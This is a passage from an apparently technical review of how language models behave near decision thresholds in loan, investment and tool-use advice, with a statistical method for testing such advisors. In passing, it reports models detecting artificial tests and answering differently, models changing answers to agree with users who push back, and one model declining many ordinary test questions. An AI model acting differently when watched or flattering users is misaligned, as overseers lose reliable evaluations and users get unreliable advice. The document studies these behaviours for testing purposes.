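The largest set of fitted curves comes from a test of whether models can identify when an action is warranted. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, put 1,880 questions to 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each question describes something in a bad state, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise.

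A rule computes how much the tool would help. The state $v$ is a whole number from −3 to 3, with 0 as normal, and the tool moves it by $m$. The evidence score is the reduction in distance from normal,

$$\Delta U = |v| - |v+m|,$$

and the right answer is yes if $\Delta U$ is positive. A very dry room is at −2. A humidifier adds 2 and brings it to 0, which scores +2, while an industrial dehumidifier subtracts 3 and scores −3. In a dangerously wet room, at +3, the humidifier scores −2 and the dehumidifier +3. A model that merely associates humidifiers with comfort will get half of these wrong.

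The table shows the median share of yes answers among the 21 models that answered without step-by-step reasoning and whose crossing points the fit could place reliably between −3 and +3.

| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of yes answers | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The models responded to the sign of the evidence but hardly to its size. The rise in yes answers between −1 and 0 was statistically significant in 19 of the 21 models, and no model answered yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. A step function predicted held-out answers about as well as the logistic curve.

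The right answer depends only on the sign of the score, so an ideal model's endorsement rate would jump from 0% to 100% as the score crossed zero. Oddly, errors didn't become rarer as cases became clearer. For the helpful tools, where the score equals the severity of the problem, the median model endorsed the right tool 43% of the time when the problem was slight and 46% of the time when it was dangerous, so the endorsement rate of such a model is almost no guide to how strong the case for acting is.

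Some of the flatness could come from errors in the scores. Language models estimated which of three bands each tool's strength fell into. When another model re-estimated 150 tools, it chose the same band for 67% of them and a neighbouring band for the rest. Such errors would make a real gradient look flatter, though they probably wouldn't hide it completely.

The step also falls one unit too low, between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and +1. All the questions that score 0 involve a tool that works in the right direction but slightly overshoots, such as an ice bath for someone who is slightly hot. Dong and colleagues concede that their questions can't determine whether the models' threshold or the rule's is wrong. A person might also think a slight overshoot is worth it. The models were less likely to recommend acting when nothing was wrong, or when the tool lacked something it needed, such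 as electricity.

### What a crossing point can hide

In 18 of the 21 models the crossing point was above zero, which suggests that these models answered yes only with more evidence than the rule required. But a logistic curve runs from 0% to 100%, and the models' curves didn't. The median model answered yes to 15% of the harmful actions and 47% of the helpful ones. If those rates are placed at the average harmful and helpful scores, about −1.7 and +1.5, a logistic curve through them has a slope of 0.5 and crosses 50% at about +1.8, although the models' answers show no particular change there. In 9 of the 21 models the observed rate never reached 50%.

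Researchers who study perception often handle this with two more parameters. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) gives the standard form,

$$p(x) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\kappa)\,F(x),$$

where $F$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The answer is yes with probability $\gamma$ however weak the evidence, and no with probability $\kappa$ however strong it is. For the median model above, $\gamma$ would be about 0.15 and $\kappa$ about 0.53, and the rise would be near zero. The two fits describe the same answers, but the first suggests a cautious threshold and the second a model that often says no for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

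A model can appear cautious because it prefers the word "no". Dong and colleagues tested for this by reversing the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. If $\tau_d$ is the true threshold and $b$ is the preference for "no", the ordinary wording gives a crossing point of $\tau_d + b$ and the reversed wording gives $\tau_d - b$. For instance, crossing points of +3.5 and −3 would mean a threshold of 0.25 and a preference of 3.25. Four of the 16 models tested had a strong preference for "no" and a threshold near zero. The other 12 remained cautious after the correction.

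Jev returns probabilities instead of text, so it can't favor a particular answer word. Its average probability still followed the same pattern, with a step between −1 and 0 and a flat stretch on either side. Asking it to rate how warranted the action was on a graded verbal scale barely made its response more gradual.

Crossing points also varied between similar models and between tasks. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. On three of four other tests of when to act, a model's crossing point barely predicted how ready it was to act. Its slope predicted how well it distinguished the cases on three of the four. A tester should therefore measure the crossing point on the task the advisor will do, particularly since training can move it.

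The questions all share one template and concern physical objects, and none asks for advice to a client. The answers show that a model can respond to evidence in a single step, but not whether it would respond to an applicant's debts the same way.

### One risk question and 800 households

Advice on how much of someone's savings to put in shares calls for a graded answer rather than a yes or no. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven commercial models to recommend that percentage for 800 real American households from a national survey. Each profile included age, education, income, wealth and the answer to one question about willingness to take financial risks, with four options from none to substantial.

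The survey asked the same people in 2007 and again in 2009. Bakshi and colleagues changed the answer to the risk question and kept every other fact at its 2007 value. The table gives the average change in the recommended share of stocks, in percentage points. The noise floor comes from giving the same prompt twice for each of the first 200 households.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Noise floor | Change per level of the answer |
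|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 | 28.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 | 28.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 | 27.8 |

For a client with $37,000 in savings and investments, a change of 30 percentage points moves $11,100 into or out of stocks. Random sampling can't explain changes this large, because the noise floor is much lower. Rewording the prompt in three ways altered the average change by at most 2.5 points.

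Models' consistency on repeated cases and strong reactions to changed facts may not be limited to finance. NTU Singapore's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary of experiments by Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, reports that models repeated decisions more consistently than people did but often reacted more sharply to small changes in a scenario. The summary gives no figures, so it is weak evidence.

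Bakshi and colleagues also measured a full response curve by describing 100 other households eleven times each, once for every answer on a risk scale from 0 to 10. The recommended share of stocks rose by 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points for each step up the scale, depending on the model. On average, the share rose almost linearly through the middle of the scale and levelled off near the top. This is the clearest gradual response among current models, though it is an average over households.

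The small steps on this scale are roughly consistent with the large steps in the table. One level on a four-option question covers a third of the range, or about 3.3 points on the longer scale. At 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points per scale point, that gives a change of 18 to 26 percentage points, close to the 19.5 to 28.5 that the models produced. A coarse question can therefore turn a gradual response into large jumps, because the client cannot give an answer in between.

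The recommendations at the extremes of the scale are harder to defend. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth. Real households with the same facts vary much less across the scale, holding between 26% and 37% of their financial assets in stocks. But real households often leave their investments alone for years, so their behaviour isn't a good standard for judging advice.

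### When the fact itself is unreliable

A model's response can be proportionate to the recorded fact and still be too large if the record is unreliable. In the national survey, 41% of people chose a different answer two years later. In a separate study in Switzerland and Germany, 36% moved by at least two points on the 0–10 scale after six months. At 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points per step, a two-point move changes the recommendation by about 11 to 16 percentage points, and none of that change is justified if the person's attitude has stayed the same.

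Bakshi and colleagues work out how much the advice should move by treating the answer $x$ as the person's true attitude $t$ plus random error. The reliability $\rho$ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true attitudes, which they estimate from the correlation between the two answers. Other facts, such as age and wealth, predict a share $R^2$ of the variation. If those facts alone predict an answer of $m$, the best estimate of the attitude is

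$$\hat t = m + \lambda(x-m), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\rho-R^2}{1-R^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.47$ and $R^2 = 0.21$, $\lambda$ is 0.33, so an advisor should treat a one-level change in a client's answer as a change of a third of a level in her attitude. If the advisor thinks a full level of attitude is worth 27 points of stocks, the recommendation should move by about 9 points.

This also affects how to set a similarity metric. The advice in this study would satisfy the Lipschitz condition with a limit of around 8 points per step on the 0–10 scale. But measuring distance as the gap between recorded answers overstates how different two clients are likely to be. A lender could make the same mistake with a credit score or an estimate of income.

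Whether the models overreacted depends on how they would treat a perfectly reliable answer. Bakshi and colleagues tried to measure this by telling the models that almost everyone gives the same answer when asked again. Five models responded to the answer about as strongly without this note as with it. Claude Haiku 5.5's response without the note was 89% as large as its response with it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77% as large. Under the formula, the figure should have been 33%. By this measure, the models' recommendations moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as they should have.

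That estimate has two main weaknesses. A model might have ignored the note because it was already discounting the answer, and then the true excess would be smaller. Some people's attitudes also really changed, particularly since the financial crisis fell between the two surveys. If the reliability is 0.57, as in the six-month study, the excess falls to between 1.8 and 2.4 times. If it is 0.8, which is higher than Bakshi and colleagues have seen for any single question of this kind, six models still overreact by 30% to 50%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 is consistent with the formula. The changes in advice are measured directly, but the claim that they are excessive depends on these assumptions.

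Advice was least stable for younger clients, changing by an average of 20.4 points for households under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also responded more strongly to each change, by 8.4 points per step on the 0–10 scale compared with 5.2 for older clients. The models limited how much stock they recommended to older clients, which left less room for the advice to change.

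### A warning note and a clarifying question

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. Bakshi and colleagues added a note that about four in ten people choose a different statement when asked again. The note reduced the average change by 4.0 to 8.7 points in six models and by 1.4 points in GPT-6.1 Sol.

The note moved the advice towards a standard middle allocation. Clients who had said they would take no financial risk were advised to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%. That may be a correction if a client ticked the wrong box, but if she meant it, the advisor has overruled her. A single answer isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

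Discounting an answer is also of limited use when the advisor knows little else about the client, and the advisor needs more information to do better. The profiles in the six-month study contained almost no other useful facts, so shrinking every response would have reduced the differences between clients about as much as the instability. Similarly, compressing the loan advisor's scores made them look steadier without preventing any flips.

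An advisor can ask whether a changed answer is a mistake or deliberate. For 200 households, Bakshi and colleagues gave the models the client's previous answer and a new answer one level away. The advisor then asked a fixed question about the change, and a scripted client replied either that she had picked the wrong statement or that the change was deliberate. A good advisor should barely change its recommendation in the first case and adjust it fully to the new answer in the second. The table gives averages over the seven models.

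| Method | Change in advice after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with advising at once |
|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Add the warning note | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Ask one clarifying question | 1.9 points | 112% |

The warning reduced both the wanted and the unwanted change by about half. The question removed nearly all of the unwanted change and slightly increased the wanted change. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation.

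These conditions are ideal because the client's replies were clear, the models didn't have to decide to ask, and a previous answer was available for comparison. A new client has no previous answer, and a real client may not know why her answer changed. In theory, averaging the answers to several risk questions would help with new clients. If each of three comparable questions had a reliability of 0.47, their average would have a reliability of 0.73, but Bakshi and colleagues didn't test this.

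### Credit-score curves

Two studies varied credit scores, as in the running example. Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma-3-12B-IT's approval curve climbed steadily, and they got the same pattern when they asked for a rating from 0 to 9 instead of a decision. An earlier version of the model, which Google had not yet trained to follow instructions, approved every application whatever the credit score, so its curve was flat. The researchers suspect that this version favoured the letter "A", which stood for approval.

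Their steady rise can't show what happens between scores of 619 and 620. Each application gave the credit score only as a range, such as 300–349, and the published curve averages over applicants with different incomes, loan sizes and deposits. Many separate steps could produce the same curve, as in the example of the 40 applicants.

Cook and Kazinnik used exact credit scores and plotted the results for Mistral 7B v0.3, a small model. The gap between the interest rates offered to otherwise identical Black and White applicants was largest at scores below 600. It was also large around the borders of the "fair" and "good" credit tiers, and it mostly disappeared above 650. The Black applicant usually got the higher rate at low scores, yet the model was more confident about approving him.

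A steep response curve would produce a gap that widens near a tier. Suppose mentioning race has the same effect as moving an applicant's credit score by 5 points. On the gradual curve in the first table, that changes the approval rate by 12 percentage points around 620 and by about 1 percentage point around 660, where nearly everyone is approved. But the model could also have been more biased near the tiers, and a steep curve doesn't explain the large gaps at very low scores. Cook and Kazinnik compared two applicants at each score and didn't measure how much the approval rate changed from one score to the next.

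A curve measured with a bare prompt may not hold for a full application. Given only a credit score and race, Mistral offered the two applicants different rates in 51% of cases. Adding income, debts and other details reduced this to 23%. Cook and Kazinnik also estimated how the offered rate varied with each of these facts, but they used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that usually fits smooth curves and so tends to blur any steps.

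### Boundaries with islands

A logistic fit also assumes that the advisor switches only once. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found that models could switch many times. They gave each model pairs of numbers labelled "Foo" or "Bar". In the simplest version, a straight line separated the two labels. They then asked the model to label new pairs on a 50 by 50 grid and coloured each point by the model's answer.

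Given 128 examples, standard machine-learning methods divided the grid into two clean regions, while language models given the examples in a prompt produced ragged boundaries and isolated patches of one label inside the other's region. This happened in models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and in OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the strongest available. Adding examples improved accuracy but didn't reliably smooth the boundaries. Shuffling the same examples also moved the boundaries.

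In a loan decision, an island would mean that an applicant is approved with a credit score of 625, refused at 628 and approved again at 631. This breaks monotonicity as well as stability, since a better score leads to a worse outcome. A fitted curve would smooth over these reversals and might look gradual. Accuracy could also stay high despite the islands if they were small.

For the open models, Zhao and colleagues always took the label with the higher score, so random sampling doesn't explain their islands. For GPT-4o they used its generated answer, so some of its islands could be noise. The larger doubt is whether the result applies to advice, because the numbers had no meaning beyond the examples, whereas a model has already learned in training that a higher credit score is better. All the models are also more than two years old, and training on similar tasks made the borders of some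 of them smoother.

### How much is known about current models

| Shape | Where it appeared | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual, on average | Share of stocks against a 0–10 risk rating | Seven commercial models from 2026 |
| Gradual, on average | Mortgage approval against ranges of credit scores | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
| Step | Whether a tool would help | Most of 21 open models, and Jev |
| Flat | Mortgage approval | Gemma-3-12B before instruction training |
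| Islands | Labelling pairs of numbers | Open models up to 13 billion parameters, and GPT-4o |

Models may respond gradually when they give an amount and abruptly when they answer yes or no, since an amount, such as a percentage of stocks, can take a middle value. But the studies also differ in their models, subjects and methods, so the answer format may not be the cause. Gemma's mortgage approvals also rose gradually on average, even though each one was a yes or a no.

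For recent commercial models, the evidence comes almost entirely from the study by Bakshi and colleagues, which varied one fact across at most eleven values and asked for an amount. None of these studies gave a current frontier model the same loan application with credit scores of 619, 620 and 621, repeated each version enough times to distinguish a real change from random variation, and recorded whether the model recommended approval.

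## How to test an advisor near a threshold

Anyone who can send prompts to an advisor can run the missing experiment on the loan application. The closest published example is *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), which gave language models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a sure amount, which ranged from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. Each of the 11 questions was asked 50 times. Most frontier models switched from preferring the gamble to preferring the sure amount within a single step. Such a sharp switch is reasonable here, since the gamble pays 10 tokens on average and simple arithmetic shows where to switch. A loan application has no such formula, so the same kind of test could turn out differently.

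### The procedure

1. Pick one relevant fact and hold the rest of the case fixed. Here the credit score runs from 600 to 640. Facts that depend on the chosen one must move with it. If a tester raises an applicant's income, for example, any debt-to-income ratio in the application has to fall too.
2. List the jumps that the domain justifies along this path before seeing any answers. Suppose that this lender has none between 600 and 640.
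3. Decide how to count answers that are neither "approve" nor "refuse". Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it declined so many questions. It declined one of them 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. If declining counts as a third outcome, the total variation distance can replace the difference in approval rates.
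4. Find the switch region coarsely, for instance with 20 answers at every 20 points from 560 to 680. Then place a fine grid where the answers change, plus a few points well outside it, because a coarse search can miss an island.
5. Write about ten paraphrases and have a person check that each one keeps the facts. Use the same paraphrases at every grid point, and alternate the order in which the prompt mentions approval and refusal.
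6. Send each prompt many times, in shuffled order and in a new conversation each time. Showing all 11 amounts together instead of separately moved Claude Opus 5's switching point by about 1.5 tokens. Repeat some identical prompts on another day to measure the noise floor.
7. Add positive controls, such as an applicant at 500 with heavy debts and one at 780 with almost none. Change other decisive facts too, as Priest did with the bank errors. If a model rejects an obviously better option at either end of the scale, Mikaelson and colleagues discard the whole response curve, because the model isn't doing the task.
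8. Check any large jump again with new answers.

### The measures

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the grid points in order, and let $\hat p_i$ be the share of approvals at $x_i$. The largest jump between neighbours is

$$J = \max_i |\hat p_{i+1} - \hat p_i|.$$

It depends on the spacing of the grid, so a tester should always report the step size with it. The local Lipschitz ratio corrects for spacing by dividing each change by the distance between the cases:

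$$R = \max_{0 < d(x_i, x_j) \le \tau} \frac{|\hat p_i - \hat p_j|}{d(x_i, x_j)}.$$

Only pairs within the radius $\tau$ count. If the similarity metric $d$ already includes the scale, a true ratio above 1 breaks the Lipschitz condition. These two measures are simple adaptations of that condition for the example below and do not come from a published test.

The width of the switch region does come from published work. Mikaelson and colleagues fit a logistic curve and take the distance over which the probability climbs from 25% to 75%. A logistic curve with slope $a$ reaches those values at $\ln 3$ divided by $a$ on either side of its crossing point, so

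$$W = \frac{2\ln 3}{|a|}.$$

They also count reversals, where a better offer gets fewer acceptances. In the loan example, a reversal is a drop in approvals from one score to the next higher one, with

$$\hat p_i - \hat p_{i+1} > 0.05 \quad\text{and}\quad \hat p_i - \hat p_{i+1} > 2.25 \times SE,$$

where $SE$ is the standard error of the difference, the typical size of its random error. Mikaelson and colleagues exclude curves with reversals, since they want one switching point per curve. In a test of stability the reversals are findings, and excluding them would hide the islands that the tester is looking for.

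An older measure, from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), covers the whole curve at once. It is $(1-\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the inputs and the answers. The measure is 0 when the answers are in perfect order and 1 when they are exactly backwards.

The last measure needs many different cases instead of one path. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) defines the flip rate as the share of cases whose most probable answer differs between two versions. To see where the flips occur, a tester can calculate it separately for each range $B$ of margins:

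$$F_B = \frac{1}{n_B} \sum_{i:\,|m_i| \in B} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i) \ne r(x_i')\big].$$

Here $n_B$ is the number of cases in the range, $m_i$ is the margin of case $i$, and $r$ gives the recommendations for the original case $x_i$ and its altered version $x_i'$. If the margins come from answer frequencies, the tester should estimate them from one set of answers and count the flips in another. Otherwise the same random variation could both make a case look close to the threshold and flip its recommendation.

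Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, grouped cases this way for models that answer yes/no questions about images. After they inserted unrelated text, cases with small margins flipped most often. The text also shifted the margins. For one model on one benchmark, an original margin of $m$ became roughly $0.55m - 1.05$. On that fit, a "yes" stayed "yes" only if its original margin exceeded $1.05/0.55 = 1.9$, a probability of 87%. Only 2.3% of answers flipped, presumably because few cases had probabilities between 50% and 87%.

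A tester should report the number of flips in each range as well as the rate. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studied models that change their answers when a user disagrees, found effects several times larger near a model's boundary. But in the most affected models, about half of the total effect came from questions they had answered with certainty.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester sends an advisor one wording of the loan application 100 times at each of 21 credit scores. The approval counts below are invented.

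| Credit score | Approvals | Credit score | Approvals | Credit score | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 8 | 614 | 19 | 628 | 70 |
| 602 | 6 | 616 | 27 | 630 | 79 |
| 604 | 11 | 618 | 31 | 632 | 83 |
| 606 | 13 | 620 | 63 | 634 | 82 |
| 608 | 12 | 622 | 57 | 636 | 88 |
| 610 | 18 | 624 | 73 | 638 | 91 |
| 612 | 21 | 626 | 74 | 640 | 90 |

The two largest jumps are 0.32, between 618 and 620, and 0.16, between 622 and 624. To judge them, the tester needs to know how much the figures would vary by chance. With 100 independent answers and an approval rate near one half, the standard error of a proportion is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100} = 0.05$. The difference between two such proportions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2}$, or about 0.07.

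If the tester had planned to check only one gap, a difference above $1.96 \times 0.07$, about 0.14, would be significant at the 5% level. Both jumps, 0.32 and 0.16, pass that test. But there are 20 gaps, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a flat curve will produce one false alarm on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 20, so each gap has to reach 3.02 standard errors, or 0.21. Only the larger jump passes. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses Holm's version, which applies the full correction to the most significant result and a progressively weaker one to each result after it.

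Those tests compare each gap with zero. But the 40-point metric allows approval to rise by 0.05 over two points, so a gap shows a violation only if it exceeds about 0.26, as the jump at 620 still does.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest jump | 0.32, from 618 to 620 |
| Largest local Lipschitz ratio | 0.32/0.05 = 6.4 |
| Width of the switch region | 16 points |
| Reversals | None |
| Fluri and colleagues' measure of disorder | 0.006 |

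Approvals fall in 7 of the 20 gaps, but only one fall, from 63 to 57, exceeds five percentage points, and it is less than one standard error. The width is the most misleading figure. The fitted curve rises by about 0.07 between 618 and 620, so a reader who saw only the width would think the advisor switches gradually.

A finer grid alone would not improve the test. With one-point steps, the permitted change halves to 0.025 while the standard error stays at 0.07, so random variation in the ratio doubles. Smaller steps therefore need more answers at each grid point, and the next table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a jump near the middle of the curve.

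| True jump | If the tester checks one gap | If the tester checks 20 gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 45 | 85 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 190 |
| 0.10 | 390 | 750 |
| 0.05 | 1,570 | 3,000 |

With 100 answers per point, a true jump of 0.15 would exceed the cutoff for 20 gaps only about 18% of the time. So a test that finds no jump is weak evidence that the curve is smooth, unless the tester also reports the smallest jump the test could have detected. If an advisor always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a few repeats are enough to confirm this, and the tester can use the remaining prompts for a finer grid.

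The jump of 0.32 is probably an overestimate, because the tester picked it as the largest of 20, which is why the tester collects new answers. Suppose 750 new answers at each of 618, 619 and 620 give approval rates of 29%, 33% and 57%. The total rise is now 0.28, and 0.24 of it comes between 619 and 620. The standard error of each difference is below 0.03, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the jump. The list of justified jumps is empty here, so the tester can report a fault.

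### Why paraphrases are not independent

The example used one wording, so its results apply only to that wording. The tester could instead send ten paraphrases ten times each at every score. That still gives 100 answers per score, but they carry less information than 100 independent answers, because a paraphrase that happens to favour approval will tend to do so in all ten of its answers.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models, gives as

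$$1 + \rho(\bar n - 1).$$

Here $\bar n$ is the number of answers per paraphrase and $\rho$ is now the correlation between answers to the same paraphrase. If $\rho$ is 0.1, ten answers to each of ten paraphrases have a design effect of 1.9, so they are equivalent to about 53 independent answers, and the standard error rises from 0.05 to 0.07. For a conclusion about wordings in general, 100 answers to a single paraphrase would be equivalent to only about nine. For the same total number of answers, it is usually better to use more paraphrases with fewer repeats of each.

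Using the same paraphrases at every score recovers much of the lost precision. If one paraphrase raises the approval rate by five percentage points at both 618 and 620, the increase cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other. The tester should calculate the jump separately for each of the ten paraphrases, average the results, and use their variation to estimate the standard error. With only ten paraphrases, the significance cutoff for testing 20 gaps rises from 3.02 standard errors to just over 4.

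*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a general version of this approach, for any test with groups of related questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as one cluster. By that standard, the loan example has only one cluster, because all the prompts describe the same applicant. It can show that the advice to her jumps at 620, but not how common such jumps are among other applicants. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for reliable clustered estimates. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time.

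Paraphrases also provide a second baseline besides the noise floor, since changing a fact always changes the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and the model's answer flipped in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence flipped 14.1%, and the difference could easily be chance, so the 14.9% alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender. When they reanalysed an earlier study of gender and writing style against this kind of baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

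Yang and colleagues match the paraphrases to the edit by changing a similar share of the text. In the loan test, it is therefore fairer to compare replacing 619 with 620 to a rewording of one or two words than to a full rewrite. They also found that measures based on probabilities detect effects far better than flip rates, which miss a fall in probability from 95% to 85%. If an advisor reports its probabilities, the tester should use them.

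### Consistency checks from 2023

Fluri and colleagues wanted to test models on questions whose right answers nobody knows. They check pairs of relations, $P$ and $Q$, such that if the inputs are related by $P$, the correct outputs must be related by $Q$. For example, a forecast of the men's 100-metre world record can't get slower from one year to the next. A single violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but doesn't show which one.

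One of their tests closely resembles the loan example. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects from real records, and wrote ten altered versions of each record, changing the seriousness of the offence or the number of past crimes. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. That percentage depends partly on the number of versions per suspect, since each extra version is another chance to find such a contradiction.

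Random changes can miss the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues also tested a smaller model that predicted whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact flipped only predictions that were already close to 50%. When they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. In chess, a targeted search found up to nine times as many serious inconsistencies as random sampling. A tester who wants the worst case should search for it and report the result separately from the average.

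Passing one consistency check is also weak evidence that an advisor will pass another. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the same checks can be run on newer models.

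### Estimating the boundary from probabilities

A tester who can see a model's probabilities doesn't have to wait for its answers to flip. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, define a language model's decision boundary as the set of prompts for which its two most probable answers tie. Their measure of how far a prompt is from that boundary is

$$\Phi(x) = \big(\log P(y_1 \mid x) - \log P(y_2 \mid x)\big)^2,$$

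where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two most probable complete answers to the prompt $x$. With only "approve" and "refuse" allowed, this is the square of the margin in Tripathy and Buckmann's study, so a probability of 0.51 gives a value of about 0.0016.

Free text allows too many possible answers to compare them all. Liang and colleagues estimate about $10^{169{,}790}$ for one small model. They instead sample $K$ answers, use the two most probable in the sample, and prove limits on the resulting error that shrink as $K$ grows.

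The method has two drawbacks for testing advice. It needs the probability of each complete answer, which many commercial services don't provide. The two most probable answers may also be different wordings of the same recommendation, such as "I would approve this loan" and "This loan should be approved". A tie between those counts as a boundary under Liang and colleagues' definition, even though the applicant would get the same recommendation either way. A tester would first have to group the sampled answers by recommendation and add up the probabilities in each group.

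### A guarantee against flips

If the margin can't change quickly, a case far enough from the threshold can't flip. Suppose the margin $m$ satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant $L$. Then

$$|m(x)| > L\,d(x, x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad m(x) \text{ and } m(x') \text{ have the same sign},$$

because the margin would have to travel the whole distance to zero before the recommendation could change. In the running example the score rises by 0.02 per point, and the margin at 630 is +0.21. Losing ten points lowers it by 0.20, so the advisor still recommends approval at 620.

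Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, prove a result of this form for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Several web pages may repeat one source, so a program first groups the pages by source, and it may group them wrongly. The recommendation can't flip if

$$|m| > L B \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far the program's grouping is from the right one, and $B$ limits how much any one group can contribute. The proof assumes that limit, a fixed rule for deciding when two passages count as the same, and a margin that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with a known $L$.

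Liu and colleagues don't measure $L$ for the language models in their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't yet cover those models. The experiments do show that grouping matters. Splitting one source's text into four records without changing its words raised the models' support for that source's side by 10 to 33 percentage points.

Apart from random error, the largest local ratio is only a lower limit on $L$, because a steeper change may exist between grid points or along an untested path. A tester therefore can't use that ratio as $L$. Testing can disprove a proposed value of $L$, but proving one requires knowledge of how the advisor works. The guarantee also covers only an advisor that always gives the more probable answer.

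### Passing without reading the case

An advisor that refuses everyone has no jumps, reversals or flips, but positive controls expose it. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* offers another check, called state-blindness, which is the share of decisions that stay the same when the tester removes the facts of the case from the prompt. An advisor that refuses everyone scores 1. A good advisor that refuses an empty application and 70% of the real ones scores 0.7, so only a value near 1 is a clear warning.

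An advisor that uses only one fact is harder to catch. If it looked only at credit scores, it would pass any positive control that changed the credit score. Mikaelson and colleagues found something similar in gambles with realistic settings, such as choosing a crop during a drought. Newer models were steadier across settings, but mostly because they compared average payoffs and disregarded the rest. Among answers that chose the option with the higher average, the share that didn't discuss the setting rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This is an improvement only if the setting should not have affected the choice.

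### Steady answers that are wrong

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models from 2025 a table of gene statistics and asked them to choose 20 genes from a group of borderline cases. A standard statistical program supplied the reference answer. Riasat repeated each request ten times and compared lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes two lists share divided by the number that appear in either.

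| Comparison | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The model's list and the reference list | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Lists from two similar wordings | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

All three models were perfectly repeatable, but only Gemini 3 matched the reference. Two lists of 20 genes with an index of 0.14 share about five genes. Claude Opus 4.5 was also perfectly stable across the two wordings, but none of its choices matched the reference. In a separate ranking task, each of its runs returned 20 gene names that weren't in the table.

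Gemini 3's low figure for wording is harder to interpret. An index of 0.08 means its two lists shared only about three genes, but some change was reasonable because one prompt emphasised statistical significance and the other emphasised effect size. The study also used only one dataset, but that is enough to show that repeating a prompt doesn't test whether the answer is right. A tester needs some cases with known outcomes, such as past loans that borrowers did or didn't repay.

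### A grid that looks like a test

Twenty-one applications that differ in only one number don't resemble a lender's ordinary work. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that models can detect artificial tests and may answer differently than they would in real use. Sending each application in a new conversation keeps the advisor from seeing the series, as long as it has no memory of earlier conversations. But a prompt with little besides a credit score may still look artificial.

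Complete, realistic applications reduce that risk. The tester can also vary names, dates and other irrelevant details between applications, but this adds random variation, so the test needs more answers. The best check is to compare the grid with the advisor's real records. If applicants with nearly identical files get opposite advice much more often than the grid predicts, the test result doesn't apply to ordinary use.

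### A description or a target

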